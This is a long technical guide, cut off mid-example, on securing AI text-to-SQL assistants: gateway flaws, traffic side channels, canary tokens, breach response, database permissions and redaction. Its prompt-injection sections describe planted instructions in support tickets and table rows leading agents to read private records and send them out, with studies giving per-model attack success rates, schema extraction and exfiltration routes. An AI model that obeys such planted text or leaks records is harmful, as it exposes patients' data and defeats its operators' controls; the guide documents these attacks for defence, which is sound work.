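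LiteLLM's April 2026 security advisory for CVE-2026-42208 describes a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks incoming API keys. Anyone who could reach a LiteLLM gateway over the network could read its database without logging in, and possibly change it. The advisory rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions from 1.81.16 up to the fix in 1.83.7. A month earlier, attackers had published two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on Python's public package index. These collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

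Criminals constantly look for such systems. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes decoy servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The attackers wanted free computing power, access they could resell, and the data in prompts and conversation histories.

An administrator should keep the gateway off the public internet, install fixes quickly and leave prompt logging off unless someone needs it. After a break-in, the administrator should replace every provider key stored in the gateway, not only the key of the user who noticed it.

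### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of the messages carrying it. Most assistants display an answer as the model writes it, so the provider sends it in many small pieces whose size and timing vary with the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether someone watching the connection, such as an internet service provider or another user of the same network, could work out the conversation's topic from that pattern.

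McDonald and Bar Or trained a classifier to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering among unrelated questions, and tested it on 28 models. For many models, it separated the two kinds almost perfectly, often scoring above 98% on a measure that combines missed conversations and false alarms. They also estimated that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, the classifier would still catch 5% to 20% of them for many models, without flagging any others.

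OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded with fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer so that its size reveals less. In Microsoft's tests, this weakened the attack enough that the company no longer considers it a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding, grouping several words together and inserting dummy messages each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

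This attack is less of a risk for database assistants than for general chatbots. An observer has to choose a topic in advance and train a classifier for it, and learns only that a conversation probably matches, not the names, numbers or SQL in it. An organisation that is still concerned, perhaps because its analysts work from hotels, can turn off the gradual display of answers if the client allows it, or use a VPN, which hides the traffic from the local network.

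### Planting canary tokens in a test table

Dragos's method also works on a small scale. The marked words described earlier show whether the tool sends a value, and a canary token can show that somebody later used it.

The tester first needs tokens that raise an alarm. Thinkst, a security company, runs a free service called Canarytokens that creates fake AWS keys and unique links, and emails their owner when someone uses one. The tester then puts a set of them in a test database:

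```
CREATE TABLE test_partner_logins (
  partner     text,
  access_key  text,
  secret_key  text,
  link        text
);
INSERT INTO test_partner_logins VALUES
  ('Orrin Foods', '<fake key 1>', '<fake secret 1>', '<unique link 1>');
```

The values in angle brackets stand for the real tokens. If the tool sends only metadata, it won't read this row, so the tester can place a different link in a comment:

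```
COMMENT ON COLUMN test_partner_logins.link IS '<unique link 2>';
```

The test then goes as follows:

1. Write down, outside the database, which tokens belong to which combination of tool, router, host, model and privacy setting.
2. Start a new chat and ask a question that makes the tool read the row, such as "Which access key does Orrin Foods use?"
3. Check in the request log that the token actually left. Without this step, silence afterwards proves nothing.
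4. Before testing another combination, put new tokens in the table and start another chat. In the old chat, the client would resend the first token along the second route, and an alarm could come from either.
5. Keep a separate token in a second table that the assistant's login cannot read. If that one raises an alarm, somebody has probably got into the test database itself.

The alarms should stay on for at least three months. In Dragos's study, some keys were used within hours, many links received visits after two or three days, the Feishu post appeared after 24 days, and one provider was still revisiting a link after more than two months.

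An opened link may not mean that the text has leaked. The assistant may have a web tool that opens links on its own, the chat window may fetch a preview, or the organisation's own security software may scan the address. A login attempt with a fake key is much stronger evidence, although companies that search for leaked credentials sometimes test them, as Truffle Security did with the keys it found on Hugging Face. These companies mean no harm, but their test still shows that the text has reached someone who should not have it.

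The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a route is safe, for the same reasons that limit Dragos's own numbers. A tester who plants one key per route and gets no alarm has ruled out little more than a thief who was testing keys on that route that day. OpenRouter plans to run such checks continuously, and organisations that depend on a router could do the same. They should put the bait in a separate table, because a fake patient in the real `Patients` table would be included in every patient count the doctors ask for.

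### Replace exposed credentials first

An organisation may learn of a leak from an alarm, a provider's notice or an employee who realises what was in a pasted query. In each case, it should deal with leaked credentials first, because attackers can use them fastest. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment on decoy servers in which thieves stole 53 fake AWS keys and tried to use each one within ten seconds. Those keys came from servers rather than prompts, but a key stolen from a prompt would work the same way.

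Suppose that the hospital discovers the connection string for `records_admin` in an affected chat. Changing the password isn't enough on its own, because PostgreSQL lets sessions that are already open continue. An administrator using a different account can block the login and end those sessions:

```
ALTER ROLE records_admin NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'records_admin';
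```

The administrator then sets a new password with `\password records_admin`, updates the programs that need it, and allows the login again with `ALTER ROLE records_admin LOGIN`. This interrupts any program that uses the account, so it helps to know in advance which ones do.

Next the administrator checks whether somebody used the old password by looking for logins from unfamiliar addresses, unusually large queries, and new accounts. New accounts matter most because the attackers in Dragos's study tried to create them. For AWS credentials, Moore's team suggests searching the logs for `artex-agent` and `artex-judge-r121`, which are labels left by an automated attack tool that one of the thieves used to check which keys still worked.

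The same applies to secrets that nobody has seen misused. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who used three of those models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed, and to check the models' answers as well as their own prompts. An answer can repeat a password that the user never typed, because the client may have sent it from a configuration file.

### Establish from the logs what was sent

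The provider's notice usually gives a period and a model, which the organisation has to match against its own requests. For Phala's incident, it would look for requests to the named DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between midnight UTC on 21 October and 05:35 UTC on 8 November. The router's usage records should show the times and models, and often the host. They will not show the text if the router did not store it.

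The organisation depends on its own logs to find out what text it sent. These may be missing, because most clients do not log prompts by default and some logs cover only the current session. Together AI's notice appeared on 21 November, more than four months after the last of the main dates it lists. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left from those dates.

Keeping every prompt for a year would create the kind of store that leaked at Together AI. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small record of each request for a year or so, with the time, user, tool, host and model, whether the tool attached rows, and which tables it read. The full text can go in a restricted log that is kept for less time. An investigator can fill gaps by rerunning the queries recorded in the database's own log, which shows roughly what they returned if the data hasn't changed much.

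If the organisation can't establish from the logs what data was sent, it should assume that the tool sent everything its settings allowed. For a DBeaver installation with the sample-row function enabled, that means up to 200 rows for each table the model read. The investigator should also check the later turns of a conversation, because the client resends earlier results with each question. A list of patients retrieved on 20 October, a day before the Phala incident began, would have been exposed if the doctor continued the same chat on the 21st.

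### Request deletion, but save the evidence

The organisation should write to every company that handled the affected prompts, not only the one that announced the leak. It should identify the account, the period and, where possible, the individual request numbers. It should also ask about copies that ordinary deletion may miss, such as stored conversations, uploaded files, test samples, flagged content and feedback.

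The request should also ask the company to keep its access logs, which record who opened or downloaded the data. The hospital may need them to work out whether anybody read a patient's record, and they could be lost if the company deletes everything at once. The company may refuse part of the request because of its safety rules or a court order. If so, it should state what it is keeping and until when.

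Deleting the leaked data prevents it from leaking again, but doesn't remove the copies an attacker has already made. Deletion therefore doesn't affect whether a password should be replaced, and only slightly affects whether patients should be told.

### Check the notification deadlines

The legal deadlines start running while the earlier steps are still under way, so the people responsible for privacy need to hear about the leak on the first day. These are the main rules for a hospital:

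| Rule | Whom the hospital tells | Deadline | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | A risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The people affected | Without undue delay | The risk to them is not high |
| HIPAA | The patients affected | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | A low probability that anyone compromised the data |
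| HIPAA, 500 or more patients | The US health department | The same 60 days | The same |
| HIPAA, fewer than 500 patients | The US health department | 60 days after the end of the calendar year | The same |

HIPAA also requires a notice to the news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. State laws can be stricter. California, for example, gives licensed clinics and hospitals 15 business days to report a breach.

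Suppose a processor notifies a Danish hospital of a leak at nine o'clock on Monday 23 November 2026. European regulators treat a controller as aware once its processor has informed it, so the hospital has until about nine on Thursday to report the leak. Weekends and holidays count toward the deadline. The hospital can send what it knows by then and add the rest later, so it should not wait for a complete list of patients. A US hospital that discovered the same leak on the same day would have until 22 January 2027 to tell its patients. If the leak affected fewer than 500 patients, the hospital's report to the health department would be due by 1 March 2027.

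A vendor has its own loose legal deadline for warning the hospital. The GDPR requires a processor to give notice "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours, and HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days. When the chain includes a client vendor, a router and a host, each can delay before telling the next. Hospitals therefore often write a deadline of 24 or 48 hours into the contract, and a buyer should check that the vendor has a similar commitment from the companies it relies on.

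Whether any of these duties apply depends on what the prompts contained. If the logs show only the doctor's original question and the schema, there is no patient to notify. In the Danish hospital's case, the doctor's own details would usually pose little risk.

If a list of HIV-positive patients leaked, the risk to them under the GDPR would almost certainly be high, so the hospital would have to tell both the authority and the patients. Under HIPAA, the hospital must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If the hospital's prompts passed through a host while attackers were copying all the traffic, it would have great difficulty showing that nobody acquired the list.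 Encryption on the connection would not help, since the attackers took the text after the host had decrypted it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. Until such a change takes effect, the 72-hour deadline applies, and the hospital must keep a record of every personal data breach, including those it decides not to report.

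## Limiting assistants that run queries themselves

Most of the leaks described so far happened at companies that had received prompts. When an assistant can run SQL itself, an outsider may be able to steal records by writing text that the assistant later reads, without breaking into anything.

Many assistants run queries through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that holds the database login and gives the model a list of tools, such as one that runs any SQL it receives. As with an agent built into the client, the query results go to the model provider automatically. The doctor's count, which used to stay on the screen, now enters the prompt along with everything else the agent looked up while finding it.

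### How stored text becomes an instruction

A model receives the software's instructions, the user's question and the rows from the database as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. If a row contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called *prompt injection*, which the programmer Simon Willison named after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text.

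Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make theft possible:

1. The assistant can read private data.
2. It also reads text that outsiders can write.
3. It has a way to send data out.

Suppose the hospital lets patients describe their symptoms on a web form and stores the answers in a table called `intake_notes`, which the assistant can read. The assistant can also read `Patients` and use an email tool set up for doctors to share reports. Anyone filling in the form could include an instruction to email the patient list to a stranger, and the assistant might follow it when a doctor asks for a summary of this week's notes. Willison points out that MCP encourages this mixture because users can combine tools from different suppliers, none of whom controls the whole system.

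Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. Filters that look for malicious text are less dependable, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets past them.

### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated such a theft on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) describes a developer using the programming editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. An attacker posing as a customer had put instructions for the assistant in one ticket. The assistant followed them, read private data elsewhere in the database and wrote it into the ticket conversation, where the attacker could read it. Access to the database met all three conditions, so the attack needed no email tool.

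Supabase's customers can protect their tables with row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that controls which rows each account may see, but the assistant logged in as `service_role`, an account exempt from those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) correctly objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server had been running with higher privileges in this case. An administrator who had checked only that row-level security was on would have missed the problem.

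Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using a second model to spot dangerous content, and found that these measures reduced the risk without removing it. Its main advice was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data", meaning the live database that holds real customers' data, though it conceded that many people who build software with AI have no other database.

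Supabase did not host an MCP server at the time. It now does, and it tells users to read its security advice before connecting one. A read-only mode runs the model's SQL as a PostgreSQL user that cannot write to the database, and disables the tools that change a project. Supabase recommends using this mode by default, but users have to turn it on by adding a parameter to the server's URL.

### How often planted text works

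*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary access control prevents these attacks. The database had a public table of employees and a private table of Social Security numbers that only privileged users could access. The attacker lacked this access but could write to the public table. When a privileged user later asked a harmless question, such as which department someone worked in, the assistant sometimes read the planted text, fetched the numbers and had another agent email them to the attacker.

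The researchers ran 3,000 tests on each of five models from 2025. The table shows the average number of questions per successful theft. The ranges cover three sizes of database.

| Model | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
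| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the schema adds little protection, though for GPT-4.1 it roughly doubled or tripled the number of questions before an attack succeeded. The averages also make the models look safer than they are, because they include planted texts that never worked. With the most effective kind of planted text, attacks on GPT-4.1 took only 10 to 17 questions even when the attacker did not know the schema. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the numbers, but when asked to copy them into the public table, it did so about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the others. Even at a rate of one in 500, an attacker would expect to succeed within five days at a company where 100 people each ask one question a day.

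In a larger study, *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,075 tests on four open-source data agents and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. In one group of 25 tests per system, they planted SQL in cells or column comments to see whether the agent would run it. This had an unauthorised effect in 6 of the 25 tests on BigQuery and none on Databricks, which often cited its own policy when it refused. In DB-GPT, an open-source agent, the attack succeeded 11 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 times with GPT-5.2. An effect limited to a single answer counted as a success, so these figures don't measure how often data was stolen.

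Newer models are much harder to fool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested coding agents by trying 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automated check also reviewed their actions, and 0.09% succeeded without the check. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent check and 19.03% without it.

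Anthropic commissioned the tests, which did not involve SQL databases. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4%, or higher if repeats of the same scenario tend to have the same result. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed the results but wanted independent confirmation. A hospital can reasonably count a resistant model as one safeguard, but the permissions of the assistant's account should still limit what a successful attack can reach.

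### Users who work out a hidden schema

A company may also offer text-to-SQL to people who should not see its full schema, such as customers or junior staff. But the SQL the model writes contains real table and column names, so someone who sees enough of it can piece the schema together.

Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, used GPT-4 to reconstruct a database's schema automatically from a text-to-SQL model's replies. They first sent the model about 50 inputs, some direct questions about the schema and others random strings of characters. GPT-4 used the replies to guess the schema, then wrote 30 more questions to fill the gaps. If the guess contained a table of students, for example, a question about their courses might reveal the names of two more tables. GPT-4 then compiled everything into a final schema.

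The only defence tested was an instruction telling the model to answer "N/A" to gibberish and to questions about the schema. The F1 scores measure how accurately table names were recovered in attacks on GPT-4, using databases from Spider, a public test collection. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

| Input | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request for the schema | 0.474 | 0.035 |
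| Random strings only | 0.652 | 0.014 |
| The full method | 0.973 | 0.772 |

The instruction stopped nearly all the crude attacks but did much less against the full method, because most of the follow-up questions look like normal use. A model that refused them would be useless to honest customers too.

Columns were harder to recover than tables. On BIRD, which has more realistic databases, the score for matching columns to their tables was 0.352, though it rose to 0.601 when the researchers started with 300 inputs. The databases had only five to seven tables on average, and the models are now old. Newer models may refuse direct requests more often, but they still have to put real table and column names in a working query.

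Klisura and Rios recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the current user may see. They did not test this, but it should protect the excluded tables, since a model cannot reveal names it never received, though it may still guess common ones. The dispute over Chicago's parking database suggested that names alone are of limited use to an intruder, so the defence matters most for tables whose names are themselves confidential, such as `layoff_candidates_q3`.

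### A separate read-only account

An assistant should have its own database account, with permission to read the tables it needs and no permission to change them:

```
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON Patients, Hospital, Admissions TO assistant;
```

Suppose a planted instruction makes the hospital's assistant try two statements:

```
DELETE FROM Patients;
ERROR:  permission denied for table patients

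SELECT name, treatment FROM Patients WHERE hiv_status = 1;
     name     |  treatment
--------------+--------------
 Maria Jensen | dolutegravir
 ...
```

The database blocks the deletion but returns the list, because the account has permission to read the table. The client then adds the list to the prompt and sends it to the model provider. The hospital has now disclosed who has HIV, and it cannot undo this once someone has read the list, whereas it could have restored deleted rows from a backup.

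With a read-only account, the assistant in the Supabase demonstration could still have read the private data, but it could not have written to the ticket, which was the last step.

Restrictions on an assistant should be set on its database account rather than in the tool that runs its queries. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in a PostgreSQL MCP server that relied on its own code to enforce read-only access. PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting protects against accidents more than attacks, because any session can turn it off.

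Queries that only read data can also overload a database. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an agent tried to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size, and was unresponsive for 30 minutes. A time limit helps if the model cannot change it.

### Column and row permissions

The doctor's count uses only two columns of `Patients`, so the administrator can replace access to the whole table with access to those two:

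```
REVOKE SELECT ON Patients FROM assistant;
GRANT SELECT (pid, hiv_status) ON Patients TO assistant;
```

The count still works, but any query for names or treatments now fails, whether it comes from a doctor's question or a planted instruction. However, the assistant can still link patient numbers to HIV status and admission dates, which is enough to identify some people.

These permissions do not hide the names of the other columns. Every user can read them in PostgreSQL's internal catalog, but the `information_schema` views show only the columns that the account may use. A client that builds its prompt from those views therefore comes closer to what Klisura and Rios recommend.

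Row-level security can limit each doctor to the patients on their own ward, but only if the database can identify which doctor is asking. Many assistants use one shared account. Wang and colleagues note that such an account can often read far more than most of its users are allowed to, and that a user can ask the assistant for the rest. The assistant should therefore log in as the individual user or pass on the user's identity in a way the model cannot alter. Listing forbidden tables in the model's instructions is a poor substitute. In tests where a forbidden request followed a long series of harmless ones, BigQuery's agent complied in 6 of 25 cases.

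Even correct user permissions don't prevent the attack that Naik and colleagues used, in which the attacker waits for someone with more access to ask a question. The assistant should therefore have fewer rights than the person using it, especially when it reads text from outside.

Permissions also do not stop people from combining answers. Suppose a user who is allowed to see only totals asks how many HIV-positive patients the hospital has admitted this year, and the answer is 212. The user then asks for the same total without anyone admitted on 3 May, and the answer is 211. If Maria Jensen was the only patient admitted that day, the user now knows that she has HIV. A rule against reporting on groups smaller than ten would not help, because both totals are large. Wang and colleagues used such sequences to get protected information out of BigQuery in 3 of 25 tests, and out of the open-source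 agents in 8% to 44%. If the account can read only a fixed view of monthly totals, the user cannot get the second total.

### A copy without production data

An assistant connected to a separate database with the same structure but invented patients has no real patient records to expose, either to an attacker who plants an instruction or to the model provider. This suits developers, who mostly need to know whether a query runs.

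Limiting the assistant to a copy of the database does not suit a doctor who wants the real number. The doctor can have the assistant write and test the query on the copy, then run the finished SQL on the live database in an ordinary client and keep the result out of the chat. The test may miss errors that depend on real values, such as a hospital name with an unexpected spelling. The copy also has to be free of real records. A renamed backup still contains production data, and a masked copy can expose real data if the masking is weak.

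### Row limits

A limit on the number of rows per query reduces what a careless `SELECT *` can send, but it does little against a persistent agent. With a limit of 50 rows, 20 queries can return the records of 1,000 different patients. A query can also join all the names in a column into one value, which counts as a single row. A limit on the total amount of text returned in a session is harder to get around. Neither limit protects a patient whose record is the only one a query returns.

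### Approving each query

Many clients can ask the user to approve each query before it runs, but this works only if the user reads the query. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of such requests. It then had 1,053 paid testers work through a session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

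Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. A doctor looking after real patients may be more careful. But the testers were professionals judging commands in their own field, whereas many people use a database assistant because they cannot read SQL.

Approval is also poorly timed for catching prompt injection. The query that reads `intake_notes` looks harmless because the injected instructions are in the rows it returns. The user's real chance to stop the attack is the next request, when the assistant unexpectedly tries to query `Patients`. It therefore makes sense to let routine queries run without approval and require it for sensitive tables, so that users see few enough requests to pay attention to them. Anthropic's data gives this some support, since users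 rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Showing users the rows before they go to the model would also help limit disclosure, which approving the SQL alone does not.

### Closing the ways out

An attacker who takes control of the assistant through planted text still needs a way to receive the data. The obvious routes are email, web requests and, as in the Supabase case, any table that outsiders can read. An assistant that answers questions about patients doesn't need access to any of these.

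A chat window that displays images from the internet can leak data, because an image's address may contain stolen text, which reaches the attacker's server when the window loads the image. The database itself may also be able to contact other machines. Antipov (2026), in *Шпион внутри базы данных* ("A spy inside the database"), reports that attackers can use the new AI functions in Microsoft's SQL Server 2025 to carry data out, and that Microsoft has declined to change them. The administrator should deny the assistant's account access to such functions and restrict the database server's outgoing connections.

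A list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it needs maintenance. In 2025, researchers got customer data out of Salesforce's assistant because its list still contained an expired web domain, which they registered. In January 2026, others extracted files from Anthropic's Claude Cowork through an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the list. Willison, who collected both cases, considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three conditions to remove. He approves of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, because it restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests with fixed rules that hold even if the model is manipulated.

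Blocking channels does not stop planted text from distorting an answer. When Wang and colleagues gave the two commercial agents a false document that contradicted the real data or policy, the agents adopted the attacker's version in at least 80% of tests. A remote model also needs an open connection to its provider, so the provider still receives any row the assistant reads.

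## Sending less: scoping, redaction and substituted names

An organisation can limit what the prompt contains as well as what an assistant can read. Scoping is the easiest method and leaves out tables that the question does not need. Redaction deletes sensitive words before the software sends the prompt. Substitution takes the most work because the software must replace those words with placeholders, then restore the originals in the answer.

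### Sending only the relevant tables

An administrator can choose which tables to send, for example with DBeaver's scope setting, or the software can choose them for each question. The Oracle program by Mishra and colleagues scores tables by keywords in the question, then adds any tables needed to join the chosen ones. In the doctor's question, "patients" and "HIV" point to `Patients`, and "Hospital" points to `Hospital`. No key connects those two tables directly, so such a program would also add `Admissions`, which has a foreign key to each. It would leave out a `payroll` table because nothing in the question matches it.

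With scoping, the model answered 62.6% of the 500 test questions correctly, compared with 62.0% with the full description. The difference is three questions, so scoping did not reduce accuracy. However, the test database has only eight tables, and choosing the right ones from several hundred is harder.

Keywords also fail when the user and the database use different words. A question may say "admit" where the schema has `Admissions`, or a doctor may write "cases" for patients. Abedini and colleagues therefore use a small local model that reads the question and the schema and scores every table and column for relevance. The software keeps the four best tables and the best columns in each. When they removed this filter, accuracy fell by two percentage points, probably because irrelevant tables distracted the models.

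The client has to score tables for relevance locally, because asking a remote model which of 400 tables are relevant would send it all 400 names.

A lookup tool can further reduce the number of real names sent. Khoeurn and colleagues tested one that supplied only the names that the model looked up. In all eight comparisons, it worked better than a tool that translated business terms into SQL. But the model also received a glossary, which describes the same data in plainer words than the schema does, so the privacy gain is small unless the software scopes the glossary too.

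Another option is to send fewer requests. Onyango and Mansoor (2026), in *An Agentic System for Schema Aware NL2SQL Generation*, describe a system in which small local models write the SQL and the software calls a remote model only when it detects an error. The system handled about 67% of queries without the remote model, and the average cost per query fell from $0.094 to $0.0085. However, it answered only 47.78% of questions correctly on the BIRD test collection. A query can also run without an error but return a wrong count, and the system would not then call the remote model.

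Scoping helps least with the most sensitive questions, because the tables the doctor needs are the ones about patients. Over several months, the provider also receives every table that anyone asks about. Scoping is still worth using because it takes little effort and keeps unrelated tables, such as `layoff_candidates_q3`, out of a question about admissions.

### Whether permissions hide a table's name

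In PostgreSQL, giving the assistant an account that can read only three tables does not hide the names of other tables or their columns. The `information_schema` views omit those names, but the account can still read them in the internal catalog.

PostgreSQL groups tables into namespaces, which its manual confusingly also calls schemas. According to Crunchy Data's *5.8. Privileges*, a hosted copy of the manual for version 17, a user with no right to use a namespace can still see the names of the objects in it by querying the system catalogs. PostgreSQL's *37.54. tables* describes the view for tables, which lists only those that the user owns or has some privilege on. An administrator can see the difference by logging in as the assistant and running both queries:

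```
SELECT relname FROM pg_catalog.pg_class
WHERE relkind = 'r' AND relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace;

 patients
 hospital
 admissions
 layoff_candidates_q3

SELECT table_name FROM information_schema.tables
WHERE table_schema = 'public';

 patients
 hospital
 admissions
```

The account cannot read any rows in `layoff_candidates_q3`, but the first query shows that the table exists. An agent that writes its own SQL could run either query, regardless of which one the client uses.

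PostgreSQL's developers do not regard this as a flaw. In the mailing-list thread *system catalog permissions* (Lane and Jungwirth, 2018), an administrator's customers each had their own namespace but could see everyone else's in the client pgAdmin. Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's main developers, replied that PostgreSQL generally doesn't assume that the catalogs contain anything sensitive, and recommended separate databases. Paul Jungwirth added that users could still list the names of the other databases, so complete separation needs a separate PostgreSQL installation. That may be worth the trouble if a table's name is secret.

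### Removing sensitive words

Redaction software searches the prompt for personal data and secrets, then deletes them or replaces them with labels such as `[PERSON]`.

*Pattern matching* looks for text with a fixed form. For example, the pattern `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches a US Social Security number, which has three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. Patterns also exist for email addresses and database connection strings. They cannot find `Maria Jensen`, because names have no common form, or the password `Winter26` mentioned in an ordinary sentence.

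*Entity recognition* uses a model trained on labelled examples to find words that are likely to name people, places or organisations. The model uses each word's spelling and the words around it. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines both methods.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) measured how much such tools miss. They created 560 short texts with invented personal data and features of hurried typing, such as abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing punctuation. They tested Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a language model small enough to run locally. The table shows the share of items each one missed.

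| Type of data | Missed by Presidio | Missed by Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 4.9% | 22.3% |
| Places | 54.3% | 52.9% |
| Email addresses | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Telephone numbers | 23.7% | 0% |
| Social Security numbers | 0% | 7.8% |
| Credit card numbers | 30.0% | 45.7% |
| Dates of birth | 0% | 1.1% |

Qwen's score for credit cards understates how many card numbers it would help remove. The model labelled many of them as Social Security numbers, but software that deletes everything flagged would still have removed them. In other ways, the test overstates how well the tools would redact. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found even if the tool marked only part of it, so half a name could remain in the prompt. On 2.5% of the messy texts, Qwen also produced output that the software could not read, so nothing in those texts would have been redacted.

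A redaction tool that misses about 5% of names is likely to miss at least one when a prompt contains many. If a doctor pastes a list of 50 patients and the tool finds each name with a probability of 95.1%, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all 50 is 0.951 to the power of 50, or about 8%.

Names are also harder to recognise in database text than in sentences. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on filtering the data attached to automatic payments, tested web addresses such as `/records/john-smith/summary` alongside short descriptions. Entity recognition found 55% of the names and pattern matching found none. The recogniser did better on running text, where capitals and neighbouring words mark out a name. A query condition such as `name = 'maria jensen'` falls somewhere between a web address and running text.

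Detectors are less reliable on real documents, even for data with a fixed pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on 1,773 scanned documents. Presidio found 97% of the Social Security numbers, compared with all of them in the invented texts, and Microsoft's Azure service found 70%. All four detectors were unable to detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive data that the annotators had marked.

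Large language models do much better on difficult cases. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found 7% of the items in the most sensitive class, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. But these models are remote, so a hospital that used one to redact its prompts would first have to send it the unredacted text. The same is true of Azure's detector and other cloud services. Using a remote detector makes sense only if the hospital trusts the company that runs it more than the company whose model writes the SQL.

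Specialised detection models narrow the gap. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its model found 68% of the personal data in medical text, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter found between 64% and 67% in medical and legal text. But only about a quarter of what Privacy Filter flagged was correct, and false alarms in a database prompt can break the query. For example, if the filter mistakes the column name `Hospital.name` for an organisation and deletes it, the language model can no longer refer to that column.

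A database client often has better information than a general detector because it can track which column each value came from. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Presidio and Google's equivalent treat every match with a known pattern as sensitive and cannot consider the rest of the table. They would therefore flag a ward's public telephone number as well as a patient's. With a database client, an administrator can mark `Patients.name` and `Patients.diagnosis` as sensitive once, and the software can remove all values in those columns without having to recognise them.

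SQL also has a strict grammar, and a program that parses it can find every literal, whether or not the value looks like personal data:

```
SELECT diagnosis, treatment
FROM Patients
WHERE name = '[VALUE]' AND hiv_status = [VALUE];
```

This is the best method for a query that the user wants to correct or speed up. It does not work on the questions people type or on free-text comments, which have no such grammar.

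Redaction fails when the model has to tell the deleted words apart. If a doctor asks whether Maria Jensen had an earlier admission than Per Holm, and the software replaces both names with `[PERSON]`, the model cannot write the comparison. Numbered placeholders solve this, and if the software stores what each one stands for, it can restore the names afterwards.

### The doctor's question in MaskSQL

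MaskSQL, the system that Abedini and colleagues built, applies this idea to table names, column names and values alike. It relies on the point made earlier, that the model needs the links between the question and the schema but not the real names. The steps for the doctor's question are as follows:

1. The local ranking model described above filters the schema. The hospital's three tables all stay in.
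2. A small local language model looks for words in the question that may be stored values, and finds "New York Hospital" and "positive".
3. The same model links those values to columns, in this case `Hospital.name` and `Patients.hiv_status`.
4. It then links the remaining words. "Patients" refers to the table `Patients`, "admit" to `Admissions`, and "HIV" to the column `hiv_status`.
5. Ordinary software replaces each table with a symbol beginning with T, each column with one beginning with C and each value with one beginning with V. It keeps the list of symbols on the local machine.

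The remote model then receives something like this, in the format used for the first example:

```
CREATE TABLE T1 (
  C1   integer PRIMARY KEY,
  C2   text,
  C3   integer,
  C4   text,
  C5   text
);
CREATE TABLE T2 (
  C6   integer PRIMARY KEY,
  C7   text,
  C8   text
);
CREATE TABLE T3 (
  C9   integer PRIMARY KEY,
  C10  integer REFERENCES T1(C1),
  C11  integer REFERENCES T2(C6),
  C12  date
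);

Question:
How many C3-V2 T1 did V1 T3?
V1 is stored in C7. V2 is stored in C3.
```

The last line matters most. Without it, the model would not know that `V1` belongs in the second table. The model returns a query in the same symbols, and the software asks it to check that query once for mistakes:

```
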